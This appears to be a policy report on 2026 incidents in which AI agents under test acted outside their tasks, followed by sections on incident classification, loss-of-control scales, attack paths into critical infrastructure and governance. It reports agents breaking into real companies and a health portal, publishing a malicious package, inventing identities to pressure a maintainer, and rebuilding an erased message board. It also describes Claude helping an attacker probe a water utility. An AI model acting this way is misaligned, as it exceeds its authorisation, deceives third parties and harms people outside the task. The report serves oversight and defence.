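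The most serious incident occurred across four of the six runs. A fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used the security company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the last incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

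The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The research model stopped. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs, even though it recognised each time that it had reached a real system.

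Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where "harness" means scaffolding. That account is reasonable for the research model, which stopped once it had better information, but less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 continued because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs it describes.

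### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

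The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the company explains that the models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", which describes the event without giving a cause.

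The Australian government was as angry about the delay as about the breach. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but didn't report it until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, began looking into the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach after nine days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and called the breaches accidental, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

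### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models, which AISI conducted to compare two simulated networks where agents try to solve security challenges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

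In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent real people messages and files, some of them harmful. Another agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents used the accounts it left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, although it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

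AISI's explanation mostly concerns its own choices. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber attacks, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

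The word "unprompted" in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* needs some care, because AISI had prompted the agents to attack something, although nobody had prompted them to target real people.

### Testing and ordinary use

All four cases arose in testing, with safeguards removed or reduced. OpenAI emphasises this about the AISI runs and about a separate incident in which its models reached the internet during tests by Irregular. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. These tests are therefore a poor guide to how often models would take unsanctioned action in a ministry or a power company.

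The tests are also hard to compare with each other. Agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of AISI's runs, whereas Anthropic found breaches in about one run in 23,500. But AISI gave every agent internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic searched a much wider range of tests and counted only successful break-ins.

The Medicare case is the most worrying for ordinary users. In the other cases, the operators had told the agents to attack something, and the agents attacked the wrong target. The Medicare agent only had to find statistics, the kind of job people give agents every day.

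AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but agents have disobeyed their users. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) mentions a coding system that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. Unlike the agents of 2026, which reached strangers, that system damaged its own user's data.

Most of these cases became known only because someone looked for them. Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach of its portal, and the first two organisations Anthropic was able to contact hadn't noticed theirs. OpenAI has since extended its review to tests going back to November 2025, so the number of known cases may well rise. All the cases so far involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Other developers' models may behave better, or those developers may not have looked as hard. After Anthropic's disclosure,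 the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two announcements in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

### Threat actor, insider, product or instrument?

Officials could classify the agents in these cases in four ways, and each suggests a different response.

For Hugging Face's security staff, the agents were in practice a **threat actor**. The agents collected credentials, divided up the work and continued for days, so the staff had to respond much as they would to a foreign intelligence service. The DHS definition of a threat covers things as well as people. The threat actor label is useful during an attack but much less so afterwards, because a government can't indict an agent or deter it with sanctions, and a record that blames the agent draws attention away from the company running it.

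It is also unclear who the actor would be. Some of the 1,200 agents refused to join the attack, and others got in each other's way. One hesitated because the target was outside its task, then continued when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The **insider** label fits the agents' position at OpenAI. They started on the company's own network, with access that staff had given them, and gained administrator rights over a research cluster. Employers know how to limit the damage a trusted person can do by restricting access and watching for unusual behaviour, and developers can do the same with agents. AISI also warns about agents that exceed their authority in settings where they have privileged access. But the agents were outsiders to Hugging Face and Services Australia.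 They had no grievance for an investigator to discover, and the threat of dismissal would not have discouraged them. The comparison helps developers design their security, but filing the Medicare breach under "insider" in a national database would mislead anyone who searched it.

Treating the agent as a **defective product** emphasizes repair. If training has taught a model to cheat, every copy is likely to have the same tendency, and the developer has to correct it whatever anyone intended. In the same AISI exercise, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in a much larger share of runs than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which supports this view. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also describes a malfunction, but an AI system wrote the text, which attributes the malfunction to the configuration of the test environments.

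One objection is that developers run such tests to find defects before release, and that these models had some of their protections switched off on purpose. A carmaker that crashes a prototype on a test track hasn't sold anyone a defective car. If the prototype leaves the track and hits someone, the carmaker is responsible, but its fault lies in how it ran the test.

The remaining view is that the agent was the **instrument of a negligent operator**. People chose the conditions in every case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Anthropic accepts that it could have checked for internet access before the tests began. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. Its position is harder to defend because its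 agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had publicly described what its own agents did to Hugging Face.

The best objection to calling the agent an "instrument" is that the word makes it sound passive. Investigators found no unsanctioned action in 112 of AISI's runs, although the agents had the same internet access and lack of live monitoring as in the other runs. Negligence also depends on what an operator could have foreseen. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed explicit instructions not to deceive strangers, but an operator who ran the same test now could hardly make that claim.

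Negligence is the best of the four descriptions for deciding who should answer for the harm, but officials can't assume it when they first record a case. They would do better to record the mechanism as agent failure and the attacker as "none", and to name the organisation that ran the agent in a separate field. This would identify who has to explain the event and repair the damage, and leave fault for investigators to decide. In Australia, a taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence in the Medicare case and whether existing law suits AI agents.

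### Does a typology need intent?

A typology needs to account for human intent, because it separates misuse from agent failure. Officials can usually infer intent from the goal the operator gave the agent, which should appear in the agent's instructions and logs. But a hostile state could exploit this by giving agents an innocent-looking test, leaving a foreign ministry's network within reach and describing the resulting break-in as an accident. If an operator won't share its logs, officials should record the mechanism as undetermined.

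An agent's own intent is much harder to use. The main evidence is the reasoning a model writes as it works, which can be inconsistent even within one run, as it was when Mythos 5 published its package. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. The evidence may also be getting worse. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its new model, Astra, can reveal about possible misbehaviour. If so, a category based on what an agent meant to do would become harder to apply.

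The goal, the authorisation and the effect are easier to establish than intent. Authorisation covers both the limits the operator sets on the agent and whether the owner of the affected system agreed to the agent's presence.

| Case | Goal set by the operator | Operator's limits | Owner's consent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Solve ExploitGym tasks | No internet access or contact between agents | No | Private data taken from servers |
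| Anthropic | Break into a simulated machine and find a flag | Agent told it had no internet access, but not where it could search | No | Three organisations breached |
| Medicare | Research medical spending | Not public | No | Non-public statistics and file names seen |
| AISI | Solve a challenge on a simulated network | Internet access allowed; no rule about outsiders | No | Attempts to deceive real people failed |

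In the Anthropic and AISI cases, the operator's limits were so loose that the agents arguably never broke them. A typology that defined unsanctioned action only by those limits might exclude both cases. Checking for the owner's consent gives the same result in every case, so the definition should also include entering a system, or trying to alter it, without its owner's permission. This would still exclude an authorised test that goes as planned.

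Safety engineers can analyse such cases without claiming to know what the agent wanted. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) starts from the actions that people or software take to keep a system within bounds, and examines how each could fail. It identifies about 250 ways to lose control and reduces them to about 30 general types. In one type, the person or software in charge observes the system accurately but has too narrow an idea of what counts as a threat. Something similar happened at OpenAI. In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't realise what the activity meant.

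The agent's reasoning still matters for repairing the model. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to establish whether an agent actively tried to deceive people and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Officials need to classify the case sooner, and can do so from its goal, authorisation and effect.

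### Degrees of loss of control

News reports often describe cases like these as AI systems going rogue, which suggests that their operators had lost control of them. Whether they had depends on how loss of control is defined. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". As Stix and colleagues point out, a model that cheats on a test could meet the first definition, because its user can't reliably direct it, but not the second.

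Stix and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research, propose three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as the extinction of humanity.

They place events on two axes. Severity is the number of people affected and how badly. Persistence is the difficulty of interrupting the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing anything further and halting whatever it has already set in motion. To find examples, they reviewed 130 works and identified 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were detailed enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They converted each estimate into a score from 0 to 100:

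score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The upper end of the scale represents $550 trillion, Stix and colleagues' figure for human extinction. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, a score of 62. They based it on a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyber attack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, and adjusted that amount for inflation. Because the scale is logarithmic, an incident that cost $10 million would still score about 47.

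The four cases of 2026 all appear to be deviations. Their operators describe the damage in servers, credentials and rows of data and don't estimate its cost, but nothing they report suggests losses near $1.4 billion. The 12 scenarios from the literature all involve losses of at least $30 billion, so none is a deviation. The scheme therefore does little to distinguish between cases in the only category that officials have needed so far.

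The graph also distinguishes brief events from lasting ones less well than its two axes suggest. Stix and colleagues found it too difficult to put a separate dollar figure on persistence, so they used the same figure for both axes. An agent that did $1 billion of damage in a minute would get the same persistence score as one that did the same damage over a year while engineers tried to stop it. They describe the graph as experimental and don't intend its boundaries to be exact.

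### A brief excursion or a lasting loss?

Officials could judge persistence more directly by asking what happened when people tried to stop the agent. If the electricity company's engineers revoke their network agent's access and the agent stops disconnecting segments, its conduct was an excursion, however much damage it did. If it finds another way to disconnect segments each time they intervene, the engineers have lost control of it.

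| Case | When the agents acted outside their task | When the operator understood | Result of trying to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | At intervals from May to 19 July | 19–20 July, despite signs in late May | OpenAI halted the runs; earlier repairs had not ended the activity |
| Anthropic | During six runs, the earliest in April | 23–24 July | The runs were already over |
| Medicare | Early on 19 June | By 12 August | The run was already over |
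| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI halted the runs within about an hour |

Three of the cases were clearly excursions. The operators were slow to notice two of them, but that doesn't show that the agents would have been hard to stop.

The Hugging Face case comes closest to a lasting loss of control. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff began repairing the service that the agents had been misusing, and the repair incidentally erased the agents' message board. By 8 July the agents had created another. However, the staff making the repair didn't understand the board's significance, and OpenAI itself restarted the tests. Once the company knew what the agents were doing, it stopped them. The case would still count as a loss of control under the EU's wording, because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its agents for weeks, but not under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*.

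Harm can also continue after an agent has stopped. Mythos 5's package could run on any computer that downloaded it, whether or not the model was still working, and stolen credentials remain useful until their owner replaces them. Officials should therefore record separately when the agent stopped and when the victim finished cleaning up. An agent copying its own model to computers beyond the operator's reach would be far more serious, because the operator could no longer stop it by halting the test. Anthropic reports that none of its models did this.

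A case can rank low on the scale and still be important. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, calls it a "major warning shot" that might be the last. OpenAI uses the same term and has tightened the monitoring of its research. Governments can record the attack as a deviation and still treat it as urgent, because it matters mainly for what more capable agents might do under the same conditions.

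## How can agents disrupt critical infrastructure?

An agent can do a lot of damage to an infrastructure company's computers without having any physical effect. For example, engineers in an electricity company's control room can lose their view of eleven substations without anyone losing power, because equipment at each substation keeps regulating the supply. The danger comes if something else goes wrong while the engineers can't see the substations.

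### How office computers connect to physical equipment

Infrastructure companies run two kinds of computer system. Office IT handles email, billing and records. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical processes, such as the pressure in a water main. Engineers often use the Purdue model to describe how the two connect. It arranges a company's systems in levels, from physical equipment at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives examples of AI at each level. (ASD's ACSC is the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre.)

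| Level | What is there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Agents and LLMs improve business processes |
| 3 | Systems that supervise a whole site | Models predict when equipment will need maintenance |
| 2 | Control-room screens and software for one process | Models detect early signs of a fault |
| 1 | Local controllers that regulate equipment | Small models balance loads or detect anomalies |
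| 0 | Sensors, valves and switches | Readings provide training data |

LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that the company has exported from its OT. The electricity company's agent is a network tool from those levels, but its permissions extend to a segment that carries readings to the control room at level 2, so a mistake in an IT job can affect the running of the grid.

An intruder in the office network usually faces several obstacles before reaching that point. Companies separate their office and OT networks and send approved traffic through a buffer zone between them. OT equipment is often old, comes from many suppliers and uses proprietary protocols, so skill with office computers doesn't transfer easily. The intruder also has to understand the plant. Closing a valve may achieve nothing if water can take another route, so network diagrams and descriptions of operating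 sequences are very valuable to attackers. Even a well-chosen command may fail if a safety system shuts the process down or staff take over by hand.

An intrusion that reaches only a company's office network can still interrupt a service. If the company doesn't know how far the intruder got, it might shut down a working plant as a precaution. Officials would then have to record a loss of supply even though the intruder never breached the plant's operational technology (OT).

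### An attacker's agent enters from outside

An attacker's agent has to get through roughly five steps to have a physical effect. It must enter the office network, find a connection to OT, gain the ability to send commands, choose a command that matters in that particular plant, and do all this before safety systems or staff intervene. Suppose the attacker has an even chance at each step. The chance of completing all five is

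0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

If an AI model raises the chance of success at one step to 90%, the overall chance of success rises to about 5.6%. These figures are invented, and real steps wouldn't be independent, but help with a single step can nearly double that chance, though most attempts would still fail.

In January 2026, an attacker completed the first step at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. The intrusion was part of the campaign in which one operator used Claude and OpenAI's models against Mexican government agencies. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* gives an account based on more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts that AI models had written. (Dragos is a company that specialises in the security of industrial systems.)

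The attacker had broken deep into the utility's office network and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that connected the office to industrial systems, identified it as an important target and looked for a way in, but all its login attempts failed. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker then turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker accessed any control systems or could see into the industrial environment.

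Claude's most important contribution was to recognise what the server was. The attacker had no earlier plan to target OT, showed no meaningful knowledge of it, and might otherwise have taken the office data and left. Claude identified the server within hours, while mapping a network by hand usually takes much longer. It also wrote and revised the attacker's tools in hours instead of days or weeks. OpenAI's models processed the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish. Neither Claude nor OpenAI's models contributed a new technique, and Dragos concludes that current models offer attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems.

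Claude never got past the login page, so nobody knows whether it could have understood the utility's pumps well enough to disrupt the water supply. Dragos says that it doesn't currently see attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that public discussion has sometimes exaggerated the danger.

Dragos is less restrained on the download page for its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, where it advertises "the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment". An official who read only that page might wrongly record a breach of the water system. Separate fields for the systems an attacker targeted and the systems the attacker reached would make this mistake less likely. For the Mexican utility, the entries would be "OT" and "office IT". For the Taiwanese energy companies that attackers targeted in July, the second entry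 would be "unknown".

The login page kept the attacker out this time, but Dragos expects such defences to become less effective as models improve. It recommends that companies also monitor their OT networks for intruders. Dragos sells products for this, so it has an interest in the advice, but a utility without such monitoring might not learn of an intrusion until its equipment malfunctioned. Staff may also have little time to react. In HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, cites a Booz Allen Hamilton finding that attackers in 2025 took under 30 minutes on average to start spreading through a network. That figure covers networks in general, and reaching a plant's controls may take much longer.

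### An operator's own agent is hijacked

Someone who hijacks a company's agent can skip some of these steps, because the company has already given the agent access. The agent must read something that an outsider can influence, and it must have permission to change operational technology, directly or through another system. The harmful command must then get past any human check and any limits built into the equipment. The hijacker may not need to know the plant well, since the agent might have the network diagrams and manuals in its memory.

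Ewbank describes a compromised agent in a hospital as "a corrupted decision-maker operating inside critical infrastructure", and adds that its harmful actions may look like normal work until the results appear. The concern is reasonable, but she also says that the danger is no longer theoretical, and her main example, the GTG-1002 campaign, doesn't show that anyone has taken over an agent belonging to a hospital or power company. It was a case of misuse, in which the attackers deceived a Claude agent that they were running themselves.

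One safeguard is to let data flow only out of the OT network. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a push-based architecture, in which the OT network sends readings to the AI system, which has no standing connection back in. A hijacked agent could then give bad advice but couldn't operate a switch. An engineer might still follow that advice, so the agencies also want staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors, voltage readings or what they can see and hear.

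With this protection, an agent can't send anything into the network, so it can't repair the network overnight, which may be why the electricity company bought an agent. A company that accepts the risk could let the agent propose each change and require an engineer to carry it out. The agencies also advise companies to log an AI system's actions under an identity clearly distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. The logs wouldn't stop a hijacking, but investigators could use them to see which commands came through the agent's account.

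### An operator's own agent fails

An agent with authority over equipment can cause a disruption without any attacker if it makes a mistake that nobody catches in time. The agencies describe several possible causes. A model can drift, becoming less accurate as conditions move away from those in its training data, for instance after a water plant changes its treatment process. An LLM can invent a plausible reading. An AI system may respond too slowly for equipment that needs a decision at a precise moment. The agencies conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

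An AI system can also contribute to an accident without controlling anything, by giving its operators too many false alarms. Suppose a model checks 1,000 transformers every day, of which one is really about to fail. The model catches 99% of real faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy transformers. On an average day it raises about ten false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 9.99) ≈ 9%

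About ten out of eleven alarms are false, even though the model sounds very accurate. Engineers who learn this may start to ignore the alarms. Staff could instead trust the system so much that they miss whatever it misses and gradually forget how to run the plant without it.

That loss of skill matters because the main safeguard is to stop using the AI. The agencies recommend that companies set thresholds at which a system reverts to conventional automation or manual control, test AI on equipment that isn't serving customers, and include AI failures in their emergency plans. Human approval helps, but the agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

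Fixed limits in the equipment work better in such cases. A controller can block any pressure above a safe maximum, whether the command came from an intruder, a hijacked agent or a mistaken one. Such limits are the best protection against all three, provided the agent can't change them. They do little to prevent harm that occurs within the limits, such as control room operators losing their view of the equipment.

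The evidence is weaker for the second and third routes than for the first. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe no real case of an operator's hijacked or faulty agent causing physical damage, and the worked example in their guidance is fictional.

### The December 2025 guidance

The NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, announced the guidance on 3 December 2025 as one of its co-authors. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it for companies that want to use AI in OT. Following it is voluntary. The guidance covers agents, LLMs and other machine learning, and has four principles:

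1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and what staff need to learn.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job, and what it would do to the company's data and existing equipment.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes.

The second principle is perhaps the most useful, because it lets a company decide against AI. The agencies tell companies to check whether an established technology would do the job before they try a more complex one. In their fictional example, an organisation wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. It sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. The AI system can read data but not change anything, and it makes recommendations to the maintenance staff.

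The electricity company's agent would do badly by comparison because it can disconnect any segment without approval. The company could have kept its screens from going dark by following any one of several recommendations, even without knowing whether the cause would be an insider, a hijacker or a bad goal.

Companies also have to deal with AI that they didn't choose. Some suppliers now build it into OT devices, which may need an internet connection to work. The agencies therefore suggest that contracts require suppliers to disclose AI features, let the operator turn them off, and report any sign that the AI could take inappropriate action. But a small water utility may have little power to negotiate such terms. The agencies also acknowledge that international AI standards are mostly written for IT, and that tools for explaining a model's decisions may not be good enough for OT.

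### Who is responsible for what

In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published a framework of roles and responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure. It covers all 16 sectors that the United States designates as critical, including energy, health care, finance and communications. *Setting the Standard*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes how the framework divides these responsibilities among five groups.

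| Group | Examples of its responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers, protect facilities, watch for anomalous activity |
| AI developers | Build in security, evaluate real-world risks, control access to models |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Assess each use of AI, establish human oversight, keep backup systems |
| Civil society | Help develop standards, support research, inform the public |
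| Public sector | Set standards through law, respond to emergencies, support safe adoption |

Each group's work falls into five areas: securing the environment, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying AI safely, and monitoring its performance and impact. DHS built the framework around the three risk categories it had already used for infrastructure owners (attacks using AI, attacks on AI, and failures of design or implementation).

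The division of duties partly clarifies the electricity company's case. The company had to assess the agent's job and provide oversight, and the developer had to evaluate how the agent might behave in real use. If the agent pursued the goal of fewer alarms too literally, the company and the developer could each blame the other. The framework assigns duties in advance but, at least in this summary, has no rule for dividing responsibility when two groups both fail to meet theirs.

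The DHS framework is voluntary, as Morrison Foerster (2025) and other law firms have noted. When DHS published it, Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported that its future in government was uncertain because it came from an executive order by President Biden that Donald Trump had said he would repeal. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the homeland security secretary, expected it to endure because the companies on his advisory board supported it. Some people outside government still refer to it. In September 2026, the SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* recommended it as a basis for shared expectations about resilience.

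Each sector has a lead federal agency, known as a Sector Risk Management Agency. The same executive order required these agencies to assess AI risks in their sectors every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the assessments for the 16 sectors and one subsector. According to HSToday, GAO found in December 2024 that DHS's instructions for the assessments didn't fully cover both the probability of AI-related attacks and the harm they could do. Without both, nobody could reliably compare likely but minor risks in one sector with unlikely but severe risks in another. DHS agreed to improve the instructions.

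Ewbank goes further and proposes mandatory minimum requirements for agents in critical infrastructure, including protection against prompt injection, a way for people to override important decisions, logs of every autonomous action, and isolation to limit the damage from a compromised agent. Sector agencies would receive the authority and funding to set more specific standards, which makes sense because a hospital and a power station need different limits. Fixed requirements would also make it easier to determine who was at fault after an incident, since investigators could compare them with what the company did.

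### When many operators depend on the same AI

A framework organised by sector works less well when a problem affects several sectors at once. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that such problems are increasingly likely because a handful of companies build the models that everybody else uses. It cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and may therefore fail in the same way.

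A flaw in a shared model can make many agents fail at once. Suppose twelve power companies each run a maintenance agent that has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more companies have one in the same month is about 0.6%, and the chance that all twelve do is negligible. If every failure comes from one flaw in a shared model, there is a 1% chance each month that all twelve fail together. Both cases average 0.12 failures a month. When failures are independent, a company in trouble can nearly always get help from its neighbours, but it can't if they have all failed too.

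Companies that use the same model give it different permissions, tools and instructions, so a flaw in the model may not affect them all in the same way. Sharing a model also lets the developer correct a flaw for everyone at once. If incident records named the model and version, officials could look for shared causes and identify which other operators to warn.

AI and other infrastructure also depend on each other. Data centres need electricity, and most have only short-term backup power. The large transformers that supply them can take months or years to replace. Power companies are also adopting AI to maintain and operate the grid. If engineers came to need AI to restore power, and the AI needed that power to run, a blackout could last much longer. A manual procedure that staff have practised would let them restore power without AI.

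Americans for Responsible Innovation moves quickly between events that have happened and events that could. The two are easier to compare side by side.

| Concern | What has happened | What analysts project |
|---|---|---|
| Shared software | In July 2025, an attacker put malicious instructions into Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations; they failed to run because of a syntax error | One compromised model weakens systems in many sectors |
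| Attacks on data centres | Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 | The loss of a few sites interrupts AI services across the economy |
| Links with the grid | Large data centres have clustered in certain regions | Many disconnect at once during a disturbance and destabilise a regional grid |
| Simultaneous attacks | Attackers have used agents to break into organisations in several sectors during one campaign | Agents disrupt physical services in several sectors at once |

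The Amazon Q case is the best evidence for the first concern. The attacker got malicious instructions into an official product, and only a mistake in those instructions prevented harm. But the product was a programming tool, and reaching a power station's controls from a programmer's computer would have required most of the steps at which the attacker in Mexico failed.

### Attacks on several sectors at once

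Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) think agents could soon conduct sophisticated attacks on many sectors at once, limited mainly by computing power. Older automated attacks could spread widely, but they did the same thing to every victim, so defenders could use one patch or one warning sign to stop them all. Defenders would lose that advantage against an agent that adapts to each network.

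Governments have mostly organised cyber defence by sector and country. If a water utility, a bank and a hospital each reported a minor intrusion to a different agency, it might take days for anyone to connect the three. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common format for alerts about agents and an international exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would combine what they see, since attackers can split their work among providers. They also want agents that interact with critical infrastructure to carry identifiers that operators can verify. Operators who could recognise legitimate agents would have fewer unknown ones to investigate, even though a criminal's agent presumably wouldn't identify itself honestly.

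The forecast is more convincing for office networks than for physical systems. Agents have already attacked many organisations at once with familiar techniques that work almost anywhere. Physical disruption depends more on knowledge of a particular plant, so an agent that succeeds at one water utility may have to start again at the next. The Mexican case suggests that models can supply some of this knowledge. If they become good enough at supplying it, differences between plants will protect utilities less, and utilities that use identical equipment will probably lose that protection first.

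### Should AI be a critical sector?

Some American policymakers want to treat the AI industry itself as critical infrastructure. At a House subcommittee hearing in spring 2026, Representative Andy Ogles complained that the current framework doesn't establish which federal agency is responsible for understanding the risk to data centres, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a sector that covers data centres, model developers, makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI services.

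CISA has proposed four tests for designating a new critical infrastructure sector. Its members must provide common functions, its disruption must have debilitating effects, existing arrangements must be inadequate to manage its risks, and it must benefit from the coordination that comes with designation. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI meets all four. Designation would give AI a lead agency, require companies to report incidents under an existing law, and direct intelligence agencies to assess threats to the sector. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* adds that designation would also give the sector access to federal services and resources.

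The first test is hard to pass because the AI sector can overlap with others. The proposal counts outside infrastructure as part of the AI sector if it was built specifically for AI, so a power plant on a data centre's campus could belong to both energy and AI. CSIS's *Why a Critical Infrastructure Designation for Cloud Won’t Enhance Security* raised a similar objection to designating cloud computing, arguing that the technology changes constantly, which makes it unclear which companies to include. CSIS also doubted that designation would add much. AI differs from cloud computing, but it changes at least as quickly.

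The government has also rejected comparable proposals. In 2024, President Biden left space systems and the bioeconomy off the list of critical sectors. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy weren't unique enough. The argument about space applies fairly well to AI, which the proposal describes as embedded in defence, finance, energy and government. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators with authority over its main functions, whereas AI has none equal to its risks. The group also says AI is vulnerable in unusual ways, such as to the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned).

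Choosing a lead agency would be awkward too. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy, although CISA seems well placed to lead on security. Using existing arrangements would be less disruptive. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the sector agencies share information about AI security through the centres that already handle cyber threats. It also wanted clearer rules on what counts as an AI incident and which incidents companies should report. A new sector would need those rules anyway.

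Even supporters of designation disagree about how much it should require of companies. The September commentary in SC Media, written when the government had still not designated AI, supports the idea but warns against using it as a "regulatory hammer" that slows adoption. It recommends that the government concentrate instead on how quickly organisations can recover.

Designation would mainly help with shared dependence, because a lead agency could find out which services rely on which models and data centres. It would help much less with a water utility's badly protected login page, since water is already a critical sector. An American designation also would not have protected the data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The case is strongest for the few data centres and models whose loss would stop essential services. Nobody can yet say with much confidence which ones those are, but sector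 agencies could start by asking the operators they already oversee.

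## How is the severity of a threat graded?

A government that must choose between securing a water utility's login page and protecting a data centre needs a common measure of how serious the threats to them are. A national risk assessment can provide one. Officials estimate how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, then compare the results on a single chart. The United Kingdom has published much of its method, and researchers in Australia have used that method to rate threats from AI, including AI agents.

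### The British method

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal National Security Risk Assessment. It came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 95 risks and linked scenarios. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials grade them:

1. The department responsible for a risk describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version once it has ruled out highly unlikely extremes.
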